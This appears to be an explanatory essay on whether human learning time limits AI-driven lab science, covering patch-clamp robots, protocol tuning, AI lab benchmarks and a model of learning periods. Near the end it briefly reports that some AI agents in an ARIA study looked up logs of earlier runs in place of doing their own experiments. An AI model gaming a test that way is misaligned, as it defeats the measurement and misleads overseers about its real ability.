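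Newer models may also become better at judging a learner's results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in places. A model that can reliably tell a failed experiment from a successful one could give learners faster feedback, especially those working without an experienced colleague. The benchmark didn't test learners, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

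Better ways of delivering advice might help as much as better advice. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which could show instructions in the learner's field of view. They cite a 2025 system called LabOS that is meant to see what a person is doing and work alongside them. In principle, such a system would watch learners as it taught them, which YouTube can't do. Researchers would still have to measure how much it shortens the learning period compared with a group using ordinary videos.

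While designing their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. These problems went away when the team switched to o1 and text. Models that handle video may have improved since then, so these problems are worth testing for but don't show that the approach can't work.

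After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an LLM group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those figures look cautious, since many people in the first trial failed at cloning because of choices that newer models could correct. They would be easier to defend if the vector step remains as hard as it was, because advice about cloning can't help someone who fails at the vector.

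Measuring the benefit will stay difficult because the models change faster than anyone can run a trial. A member of the trial's team writes in the METR post that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. The post proposes a new trial about every six months. Since recruitment and setup make up most of the cost, each trial could test several models at once, and each would add another internet-only group to the human baseline.

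## How quickly have machines acquired these skills?

The best-documented machine, a robot that patch-clamps neurons in living mice, took engineers roughly two years to develop, which is longer than a person takes to learn the skill. It then succeeded about as often as a trained person. Later robots can work for hours with little help, and anyone with the same equipment can copy their software, but patch-clamp robots still weren't widely used by 2019.

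### Programming, tuning and training

"The machine learned the technique" can mean three things. In programming, people work out the steps and write them into the software. In tuning, people fix the procedure and the software searches for the best settings, such as doses and times. In training, the system works out what to do from data, which may come from its own attempts or from examples people provide.

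Only training resembles how a student learns. The systems described here mostly use it for one part of a procedure, such as recognising a cell in an image, and rely on programmed steps for the rest.

### A programmed robot for living brains

*Automated whole-cell patch-clamp electrophysiology of neurons in vivo* (Kodandaramaiah, Talei Franzesi and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that works without seeing the cells. The robot quickly lowers a pipette to the chosen depth, then checks the tip's electrical resistance. If the resistance has risen by more than 0.3 megaohms on the way down, the tip is probably dirty or blocked, and the robot rejects the pipette.

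Otherwise the robot advances the pipette two thousandths of a millimetre at a time and measures the resistance after each step. The resistance rises when the tip meets a cell. A single high reading could be noise, so the robot stops only when the resistance rises over several steps in a row, typically by 0.2 to 0.25 megaohms over three steps. For a 6-megaohm pipette, that is about 4%. The robot then forms the seal and breaks in with a brief voltage pulse.

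Experienced human operators also look for a pulsing in the current, caused by the animal's heartbeat, which gets stronger when the tip meets a cell. The team saw this pulsing but left it out of the program because it varied too much from cell to cell.

To find the rules, the team examined each action and decision in manual patching and measured what predicted success. Kodandaramaiah reports, for example, that pipettes whose resistance had risen by 0.5 megaohms during the descent later gave readings about two and a half times as variable as those with no rise, so the team could discard bad pipettes before trying to patch a cell with them. The team worked out the rules using 17 mice and ran the main test on 16 others. All the rules came from work in the cortex, but the robot also succeeded in the hippocampus, which lies deeper.

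Reports of the success rate differ. In the journal paper, the robot made 24 recordings in 73 attempts (33%), compared with 29% for the team's manual attempts. Dance, in *Robots Trained in Patch-Clamp Experiments*, gives the same two percentages. *Robot Reveals Inner Workings of Brain Cells* (2012) gives about 40%, which seems to be the journal paper's rate for attempts in which the pipette reached the right depth unblocked (24 of 55, or 44%). The thesis gives 24 of 73 in a table but 23 of 79 (29%) in the text. The 33% rate is the best one to compare with a person's, since people's pipettes get blocked too.

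The robot's lead of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points below the person's to 20 points above it. The robot and the person both took about five minutes from starting the search to getting a recording.

### Counting the engineers' time

Kodandaramaiah learned to patch by hand in about four months and realised that the "art form" consisted of standard tasks and decisions that a robot could carry out. A fair estimate of how long the machine took to learn has to include the time people spent learning the technique and working this out.

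The thesis dates the first hardware prototypes, for a version with several pipettes, to autumn 2009, and more advanced ones to summer 2010. The journal received the paper at the end of August 2011, so the work took about two years, probably including the four months of manual practice. This figure is rough because Kodandaramaiah doesn't say exactly when the work began and also worked on other projects. Two supervisors, several undergraduates and experienced colleagues helped.

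The project followed earlier attempts to automate patching with glass pipettes, which began in the 1990s, according to Annecchino and Schultz. *A novel method for patch-clamp automation* (2006) describes a robot that patched cultured cells and handled its own pipettes. It succeeded about 30% of the time, using the variant of the technique that makes small holes in the membrane.

### Working for hours unattended

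The 2012 robot needed someone to replace the pipette after each attempt. PatcherBot, built by Kolb and colleagues in 2019, washes its pipette in detergent and reuses it. In one demonstration, a fresh pipette that wasn't cleaned sealed onto one cell and then failed on the next five. With cleaning, a pipette could patch about ten cells before the quality dropped.

A person still loads PatcherBot's pipette, calibrates the machine and selects the cells on a screen, which takes about four minutes. PatcherBot uses a camera to find the selected cells again and correct the pipette's position, but its developers programmed each step.

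Kolb and colleagues report that PatcherBot, working on cultured cells, succeeded in 77% of 70 attempts in one set of tests and 67% of 202 attempts in another. People often report success rates of 60% to 70% in similar experiments. During the larger set, four runs of four hours each, someone had to change the pipette and recalibrate about once an hour. PatcherBot reached three hours without any help in separate runs, where it held each recording for 20 minutes and succeeded in 43% of attempts.

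The headline speed of 16 cells an hour comes from tests with two pipettes at once. With one pipette, the four-hour runs produced 136 recordings in 16 hours in total, or 8.5 an hour. At that rate, the machine would still match an experienced person's ten or so cells a day in a little over an hour, at least for one-minute recordings of cultured cells.

Moving the robot from cultured cells to brain slices required more programming. In a slice, the pipette pushes the tissue and shifts the target cell, so the developers added software that tracks the cell's outline during the approach. Because resistance rises more slowly in slices during sealing, they also set the threshold below which the robot increases suction ten times lower than in culture. A student who changes tissue also has to adapt, but can often do so by trial and error.

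The robot could work for long stretches, which helped its developers improve the technique. To test whether another detergent cleaned pipettes better, they needed hundreds of recordings, which would be tedious to make by hand. They found that a detergent containing a protein-digesting enzyme kept a pipette usable through 30 cleanings, three times as many as before.

### Results from other patch-clamp robots

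Several groups have built robots for harder or more specific tasks. *Advances in the automation of whole-cell patch clamp technology* (Suk, Boyden and van Welie, 2019) reviews those built up to then. Suk and Boyden helped to develop some of them.

| Preparation | Robots' success rate | People's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised mice, first cell the pipette meets | 33% | 29% | Kodandaramaiah and colleagues |
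| Anaesthetised mice, a chosen cell | 22% for each of two robots | 10–20% | Suk and colleagues |
| Awake mice | 17% for each of two robots | Not given | Suk and colleagues |
| Brain slices, robot with frequent human help | 68% | 35% | Suk and colleagues |
| Brain slices, later robots | 43–51% (2019), 52% (2024) | 30–80% | Kolb and colleagues; *Patch-walking* |
| Cultured cells, short recordings | 67–77% | 60–70% | Kolb and colleagues |
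| Cultured cells, 20-minute recordings | 43% | Not given | Kolb and colleagues |

The robot's 68% success rate covers all 44 attempts, including 21 in which a person had to step in, often because the pipette was in the wrong place or the seal wouldn't form. It therefore gives the robot credit for what the person did. The robot succeeded in 83% of the attempts it completed alone, more than twice the manual rate, but that figure leaves out many of the difficult cases.

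Tissue matters about as much for robots as for people. In the thalamus, deep in the brain, blood vessels blocked around three-quarters of pipettes on the way down. Engineers programmed a robot to back up, move sideways and try again whenever the resistance jumped. This cut blockages to 18% and raised the success rate about tenfold, to only 10%.

More recent systems rely partly on trained software. *Automatic deep learning-driven label-free image-guided patch clamp system* describes a robot with software trained on neuron images to find healthy cells in unstained brain slices. The robot recorded from 100 rodent and 74 human cells. *Coarse-to-Fine Learning for Multi-Pipette Localisation in Robot-Assisted In Vivo Patch-Clamp* describes a 2025 system that uses trained software to locate several pipettes during work in living animals. *Harnessing the potential of human induced pluripotent stem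 cells*, a review, says machine learning helps with the procedure in two ways, by recognising cells and by correcting the pipette's position.

Researchers still program some control systems by hand. *Robotic Fast Patch Clamp in Brain Slices* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which people write rules with graded terms such as "slightly too slow" instead of sharp cut-offs.

Success rates in slices barely changed between PatcherBot in 2019 and the patch-walking robot in 2024, which recorded from 71 cells in 136 attempts. The newer robot does, however, find connected neurons faster by coordinating two pipettes. Tissue quality may now limit the success rate more than technique does, but the two teams used different slices, so comparing their results can't confirm this.

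### Tuning a stem-cell protocol

Stem-cell culture provides the best example of tuning. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) used a two-armed laboratory robot to turn iPS cells into retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of brown cells that supports the retina. They could easily score the result from photographs by measuring the share of each well that had turned brown.

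Kanda and colleagues first programmed the robot to follow the protocol that people used. The robot operated without errors and every well contained some brown cells, but the yield was too low. They concluded that the written protocol had left out physical details, including movements that nobody had recorded. Tacit knowledge therefore gets lost between a person and a robot much as it does between two laboratories.

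The team then chose seven settings to vary, including the dose and timing of chemicals, how long an enzyme loosened the cells from the dish, and how forcefully the robot pipetted them. These allowed about 200 million combinations, from which the software chose 48 for each round. It used the results so far to predict which combinations would score well, and spread out its choices so that they weren't all nearly the same.

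The robot tested 143 conditions in three rounds over 111 days. The best single well scored 0.86 in the first round, 0.83 in the second and 0.91 in the third. Because the highest score in a large group is usually partly due to luck, the team repeated the five best conditions alongside the original one. Their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the original.

The reported 88% improvement is the rise from 0.43 to 0.81, the best of the five results. The average improvement across all five is 76%, which is still large. But both are gains over the robot's own weak start, so they don't show that it outperformed a skilled person.

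The tuning could not shorten the feedback time, because the cells still needed 34 days after replating before the robot could score them, just as they would for a student. But the robot got more from each round by testing dozens of conditions in parallel.

The project took 185 days, including the first trial and the final repeats, and the robot ran for 995 hours. That excludes the time people spent programming its movements. People also picked the seven settings, set their limits and decided how to score the wells. On some days, only people worked on the cultures. After scoring, people purified the cells and tested whether they behaved like retinal cells. *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the study, says the platform still needs improvement before it can handle the whole process.

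### Software for cryo-EM and organoids

In cryo-EM, software now does most of the screening and data collection at the microscope, while people still prepare the protein and grids and make the final judgement on the ice and particles. Most of this software is programmed, but some needs training, such as the particle-picking program that the Vermont laboratory trained on its GroEL images.

Organoid software, such as the program that predicts a culture's later state from early photographs, now makes some of the judgements that experts used to make, but a person still has to grow and feed the cultures.

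### Learning from demonstrations

Training a robot to do a whole manual task is faster than programming it to do so, but the documented tasks are much simpler than the four frontier techniques. In *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026), people operated a two-armed robot by remote control to record 500 demonstrations of cleaning a test tube and 400 of each of the other laboratory tasks. The recordings lasted about eight hours and training on a desktop computer took about 18 more, a total of just over a day, not counting the time spent building the robot and designing the software.

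*Haptic-Informed ACT with a Soft Gripper and Recovery-Informed Training* (2025) describes a task closer to delicate biological work, in which a robot learns from people how to pick up and place imitation egg cells. Demonstrations usually show only successes, so a robot may have no example to follow once it drifts off course. The researchers therefore included examples in which the robot failed and then recovered. Human trainees also learn from mistakes, and an expert's polished demonstration can leave out how to recover from them.

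Extending this method to patch clamping would require more than additional demonstrations. A robot can try again with an imitation egg cell, but a poor approach to a neuron can dirty the pipette or damage the cell. With brain organoids, a demonstration may look perfect but turn out weeks later to have produced a bad batch.

### Copying a skill

Each person has to learn a technique individually, but once a robot works, its program can run on another identical machine straight away. Suk and colleagues estimate from experience that a novice needs at least four to six months to learn image-guided patching in living animals. Like other robot builders, they have some reason to stress the difficulty, but their estimate is close to Kodandaramaiah's four months.

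The best evidence that copies of a robot work about as well as the original comes from one laboratory. Kodandaramaiah, Flores and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-neuron intracellular recording in vivo via interacting autopatching robots*, ran four coordinated copies of the 2012 robot on the same brain. In anaesthetised mice, 52 of the 164 pipettes (32%) got a recording, almost the same as the single robot's 33%. The team never recorded from four cells at once in 41 trials, which isn't surprising, because if each pipette succeeds independently about a third of the time, all four will succeed in only about one trial in 100.

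Evidence from different laboratories is less direct because they usually built their own robots rather than copying one, but their results agree well. The two robots that patch chosen cells came from separate teams, and both succeeded 22% of the time. A robot with different software succeeded 17% of the time in awake mice, the same rate per pipette as the four-pipette system. Laboratories can also adopt parts of a system. Another group combined pipette cleaning with automated pressure control and used up to ten pipettes at once in rodent and human brain slices.

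None of these studies took a finished robot to a second laboratory and counted its attempts there. That would be the fairest test, because a group that builds its own robot probably learns much of the skill while building it.

Identical machines can also produce different results because the cells differ. Kanda and colleagues say that researchers must find suitable culture conditions for each cell line, and sometimes for each batch, so the settings their robot found may not suit another patient's cells. Copying the machines would still remove some of the variation that people introduce, such as the differences in feeding habits between the five StemBANCC laboratories.

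### Why patch-clamp robots spread slowly

In 2019, seven years after the first robot for living brains appeared, Suk and colleagues wrote that it had "yet to be widely adopted across different laboratories". This is good evidence because one of them, Boyden, had helped to invent the robot and had reason to report wide use. They cite three studies that used the robot for research, at least two of them led by people who had also worked with its developers.

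The robot was fairly easy to obtain. Dance reports that the team had founded a company to sell the equipment, and the developers gave the software away. They later estimated that a laboratory could set it up in a week if the user had some experience with patching and rodent surgery.

That condition probably explains much of the slow uptake. The robot takes over the search, the seal and the break-in, but people still have to make the pipettes, open the skull and, for image-guided work, remove the membrane over the brain without damaging the tissue. Suk and colleagues say both operations take a lot of training. Someone who buys the robot to avoid months of practice still has to learn the surgery, because the robot can't make good recordings if the brain is damaged.

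Engineers have started to automate these steps as well. Some robots can drill through the skull, stopping when the electrical conductance at the drill tip shows that it has reached the other side. Others have been less successful. One system that changed pipettes from a preloaded carousel got recordings in only 9% of attempts, perhaps because the waiting pipettes became dirty or clogged. Image-guided robots also need an expensive microscope.

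Automated patching seems to have spread more easily in drug development, judging by the many competing commercial machines that Annecchino and Schultz list. Most of these machines suck loose cells onto tiny holes in a plate instead of steering a pipette to a cell as a person would, so nobody needs the manual skill. They can test many drugs quickly, but they can't record from a neuron still in place in the brain, which is what most people who spend months learning to patch brain tissue want to do.

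## Does human learning time limit AI-driven science?

Human learning time will probably delay AI-driven science more than it limits its eventual speed. In a plausible case, AI could cut a laboratory's learning period from 490 days to 230. A tenfold cut would also need faster setup, and either much faster feedback or success on almost the first try. But a field can make many more discoveries a year if it trains many people, or copies many machines, at the same time.

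### The argument and its rivals

The argument that learning time is the limit runs as follows:

1. Rapid progress in experimental science needs frontier techniques.
2. People take months or years to learn these techniques.
3. AI can't shorten that time much.
4. So AI-driven science will advance at about the pace at which people learn.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but several writers defend parts of it. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, expects robots to take over laboratory work one task at a time, starting with those that laboratories repeat on a huge scale. He thinks people will keep doing most of the rarer procedures until machines can do skilled manual work in general, including plumbing. Carroll, who did cryo-EM during his PhD, once bought a fresh coconut for an experiment because its water helps plant cells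 regrow their walls. Harshly processed coconut water doesn't work, and nobody has identified all the ingredients that matter.

McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Scientists interviewed about hands-on work for *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) felt that AI could not match the tacit knowledge of human experts.

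McCarty was replying to Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known statement of the opposite view. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Forethought, the research group behind their paper, calls a century of progress in a decade likely even under conservative assumptions.

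Amodei also accepts that experiments limit how fast AI can advance science. He says that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. For those reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He and McCarty disagree mainly about how much AI can achieve before laboratories get faster.

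### Using laboratories that already have the skill

Even if progress depends on frontier techniques, new people may not have to learn them, because AI could direct laboratories that already have the skill. Amodei compares this to a professor telling graduate students which experiments to run. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also describes AI directing human workers in the first of three stages of rapid physical growth, before robots take over the work.

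Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks lets scientists anywhere order experiments that its robots carry out. Ginkgo and OpenAI connected an AI agent to the robots and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins. After several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the agent had cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. But this method makes proteins without living cells, so the work is mostly mixing liquids, which robots do well, and doesn't require waiting for anything to grow.

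Far fewer laboratories can use the harder techniques. In 2012, only about 30 in the world made whole-cell recordings in living animals. An AI-driven project that needed ten times as many recordings would soon run out of people able to make them.

Training more people would perhaps take less time than we might expect. Suppose each of those 30 laboratories had one expert, and every expert trained one newcomer every six months. The number of experts would double twice a year, reaching 240 after 18 months and 480 after two years. This is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody gives up, there are enough microscopes and animals, and each newcomer can teach as soon as they have learned. Experts would also make fewer recordings while teaching. Still, it shows that a learning period of several months can delay a tenfold expansion by a couple of years without preventing it.

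A new technique is harder to spread because at first only its inventors can do it. This complicates Amodei's forecast that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. If he is right, laboratories could have around ten major new techniques to learn each year instead of one. Some would be easy to learn and some would replace older skills, but AI would still add to what people have to learn.

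A different reply is that ideas are scarcer than skilled experimenters. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited". Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Both men work for companies that would benefit if discoveries were generally limited by intelligence. The example shows that scientists can take decades to think of a good idea, but an AI that had thought of this use for CRISPR in 1990 would still have needed people to make it work.

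### Weeks for a person, months for a laboratory

The claim that people need months or years to learn a technique is too strong when training is organised. People learned the HIV antibody test, for example, in about four weeks. The claim is much closer to the truth for laboratories, which also need time for setup and checks. The HIV laboratories took roughly a year, so an AI tutor that halved the training time but changed nothing else would have saved them about two weeks.

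Even experts have to learn on each project, because new proteins and cell lines need their own conditions. An AI that sends work to an experienced laboratory may still have to wait while its staff find settings that suit an unfamiliar sample, though they should need fewer rounds of testing than a beginner.

### How much could AI shorten the learning?

AI could save the most time by finding errors that people miss. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After investigating for six months, the team found that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI that had listed the gasket as a possible cause in the first week might have saved most of those months.

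Rodriques draws a more pessimistic lesson. A robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there, so he expects people to stay involved until robots can do that. This is a good objection to replacing people, but a weaker one to having AI advise them, since a person with an AI's list of possible causes could have looked for the film. It is harder to say whether that list would have been short enough to be useful.

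Hou and colleagues report one case in which such advice helped. A psychology student was about to cancel a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card, and ChatGPT took her through the possible causes and workarounds. But there is far more troubleshooting advice online for graphics cards than for brain organoids.

AI can also introduce errors, as it did for some of the novices who tried to clone DNA in Active Site's trial. A neuroscientist told Hou and colleagues that his group spends six months training rats and three months building the devices it implants in their brains. The operations can last 8 to 16 hours, and one wrong answer from AI could kill the rat and waste that work. He asks how much time AI saves "versus how much time does it cost me if it's wrong".

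Other scientists in the study couldn't easily use AI at the bench because they wear contaminated gloves, work in clean rooms that ban phones, or make recordings that Wi-Fi might disturb. Better devices could solve some of these problems. The study describes the opinions of 12 people, mostly early in their careers, and didn't test whether AI would have given them good advice.

Tests of AI models give the sceptics some support. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which covers planning for DNA cloning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed fewer than half the tasks even at its highest reasoning setting. The tasks required no manual skill, and cloning is much more routine than the frontier techniques.

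*EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests manual skill separately from scientific judgement. AI agents control a simulated robot arm to carry out physics and chemistry experiments. On five tasks, three agents succeeded at most 20% of the time. They succeeded at least 70% of the time when the simulator carried out every operation for them, but telling them which method to use didn't help. On these tasks, the agents evidently had a good idea of what to do but couldn't carry it out with the arm.

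Judgement was a problem too. In about half of their failures, the strongest agents collected good enough readings but then reported a wrong value or left the experiment unfinished. In 80% of the runs where the task was to find the best design, the agent measured one design at most. It therefore had no measurements of different designs to compare, which suggests these agents would be poor at the repeated correction that a difficult technique requires. Newer agents may do better, since judgement looks easier to train than hand skill.

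The other way AI could shorten learning is by copying a machine's skill, which is worth doing only if enough people want the same procedure. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, assumes that an engineer needs 40 hours to set up a moderately complex procedure on a robot, at a cost of about $4,000. That comes to 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs, but $80 a run over 50. Many laboratories change their procedures from week to week, so they never run the same one 10,000 times.

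AI could make robots easier to set up by translating a scientist's instructions into commands, and several start-ups are working on this. Mahajan also thinks robots will soon be able to notice and correct small faults, such as a badly seated pipette tip. He thinks robots that can repeat a whole procedure after watching a video of a student doing it are much further off, though he warns that this judgement could be out of date within a year.

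AI can help with the work around the experiment. A laboratory manager commenting on Mahajan's essay reports getting two to three times as much done per week after two weeks with an AI agent, which drafts protocols and writes up the laboratory journal from dictation. In the manager's view, success in the laboratory is 80% preparation and only 5% carrying out the experiment. This is the impression of one enthusiastic person who already had the skills. If it is roughly right, AI could speed up experienced laboratories a lot while doing little to improve a beginner's manual skill.

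### A 490-day example

Speeding up part of a job helps less than people tend to expect. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

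The same reasoning applies to the earlier model of a learning period. If a laboratory taking up a cell-culture technique spends 90 days on setup, needs ten rounds of 28 days each, and loses 120 days to an unnoticed error, its learning period is 490 days.

These numbers are invented but reasonable. Reprogrammed cells take about four weeks to form colonies, and Rodriques's laboratory lost more than 120 days because of its gasket.

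If AI halved the number of rounds by suggesting better corrections, and caught the hidden error immediately, the laboratory would finish in 230 days, about twice as fast. The table shows the effect of further changes.

| Case | Setup (days) | Rounds × feedback time | Hidden error (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 | 10 × 28 | 120 | 490 | – |
| AI catches the error | 90 | 10 × 28 | 0 | 370 | 1.3 times |
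| AI also halves the rounds | 90 | 5 × 28 | 0 | 230 | 2.1 times |
| The laboratory is also fully equipped at the start | 0 | 5 × 28 | 0 | 140 | 3.5 times |
| Results also arrive in 9 days | 0 | 5 × 9 | 0 | 45 | 10.9 times |

A tenfold gain means finishing in 49 days. Setup alone takes 90 days, so even a perfect teacher couldn't meet that target unless setup time also fell. If the laboratory has everything it needs on the first day, the main obstacle becomes feedback time. Each round takes 28 days, so only one fits before day 49. To fit in five rounds, the laboratory would need each result in less than ten days.

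Researchers could get results sooner by using a reliable early check instead of waiting for the full result, or by switching to faster-growing organisms. McCarty points out that the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, every 9.4 minutes. Switching to *V. natriegens* could take a day or two off cloning, which now takes up to a week, but it doesn't help someone who needs human neurons. Human cells divide about once a day. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* argues that faster results would also let researchers identify the root causes of errors sooner, which would reduce the time lost to them.

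Some people think that very capable AI would find more radical shortcuts. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can rule out ways to speed up or get around the bottlenecks. That is fair, and the 28 days in the example are only an assumption. But someone has to check a shortcut against the slow method at least once before a laboratory can rely on it.

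Copying a machine could also produce a tenfold gain. If a second laboratory could install a finished robot in 21 days and confirm in one 28-day round that it works, it would be ready in 49 days. The first laboratory would not benefit, and the second would need more rounds if its cells behaved differently.

### A delay or a speed limit?

Science as a whole could more than double its speed even if AI only doubles the speed of learning. The tenfold increase that Amodei predicts is in discoveries per year, and laboratories can work on many projects at once. If 100 laboratories start learning a technique on the same day and each needs 230 days, all 100 can be using it within a year.

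Learning time limits the pace when projects must be done one after another. Suppose each project needs a new technique and can't begin until the previous one has finished. Only seven learning periods of 490 days, or fifteen of 230 days, fit into ten years, even if the projects take no time beyond that.

The disagreement depends largely on how often one discovery has to wait for another. Amodei thinks many and perhaps most major discoveries are independent, but he bases this on his general experience as a biologist rather than a count. Someone could check by listing important discoveries and recording which earlier techniques each one needed and how long those techniques had been available.

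Large numbers of robots would help mainly where work can be done in parallel. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do cognitive work could do physical work too, and that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour could ultimately double in days. Either rate would end the shortage of skilled labour if the robots could do delicate work. A thousand robots could test a thousand conditions at once, which would reduce the number of rounds of experiments, but they couldn't make a brain organoid mature faster.

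### A fair test against the human baseline

Comparisons between the speed of AI and people can mislead. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, where AI and robots make new materials, goes through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But that is the speed of a finished system that people have been running and improving for three years. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and may have to fix it remotely. The A-Lab also works with powders and ovens, which give results much faster than growing cells. And a fast experiment isn't always reliable. The team had to correct an early paper after other researchers questioned whether its materials were new.

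A fair test would compare how long people and AI take to acquire the same skill. Whole-cell recording in mouse brain slices would be a good choice, because attempts take minutes and success is easy to score. One group of beginners would get ordinary training, a second would get the same training plus AI, and a third group would be AI-controlled robots. All three would use the same kind of microscope and amplifier, and the same staff would prepare their slices. The endpoint would be passing the LC-CUSUM test, with the acceptable and unacceptable failure rates fixed beforehand. All three groups would then switch to an unfamiliar type of neuron to show how much they had to relearn.

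The researchers would need to control or record seven things. Leaving any of them out would bias the result:

| Left out | What goes wrong | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Same endpoint | One side stops at first success while the other has to become reliable | The side with the easier endpoint, often AI, because a demonstration needs only one success |
| Same equipment | A purpose-built robot competes with a student on a shared, ageing set-up | Usually AI, but people if the robot has to use tools made for hands |
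| Starting experience or training data | The AI has learned from records of the same task, or the "beginner" has patched other cells for years | The side with the hidden head start |
| Number of attempts | A machine works all night and uses ten times as many samples | AI |
| Calendar days | A person who needs few attempts but practises once a week looks quick | People |
| Expert help | Staff repair the robot, or a mentor corrects the student, and nobody records it | The side that got more help |
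| Development time | The engineers' years of work disappear from the total | AI |

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has run into some of these problems. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. The researchers had to isolate each run, because an agent that finds an earlier answer skips the learning the test is meant to measure. Human learners likewise should not see each other's notes unless the AI can see them too.

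The agency's second task was to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own programs, Google's Gemini 3.1 produced the best material on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used about 35. Gemini would have won a test that ignored the number of experiments, although a laboratory with expensive samples might prefer GPT-5.4. Rowstron and Chadha also compared the agents with an ordinary optimisation program that they had prepared for the task. A test of laboratory skill should include a conventionally programmed robot for the same reason, to show how much of the success is due to AI.

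The researchers should report every run, including failures. For the virtual worlds, Rowstron and Chadha kept the best of three runs for each model. Doing the same with people would mean training three students and publishing only the fastest time. The results should also include students who drop out.

Development time is the hardest to count fairly, because each laboratory's share depends on how many laboratories use the machine. The first robot for patching neurons in living mice took about two years to build, whereas its developer learned to do it by hand in about four months. Counting the full two years for one laboratory makes the robot look far slower than learning by hand, while omitting them leaves only the week needed for installation. If seven laboratories shared the development time equally, each would count about 104 days plus that week, slightly less than the time needed to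 learn by hand. With six laboratories, the total would be slightly more. Even this comparison favours the robot, because several engineers worked on it and each laboratory still needs someone who can do the surgery. It is fairest to report one figure for the first working machine and another for each additional copy.
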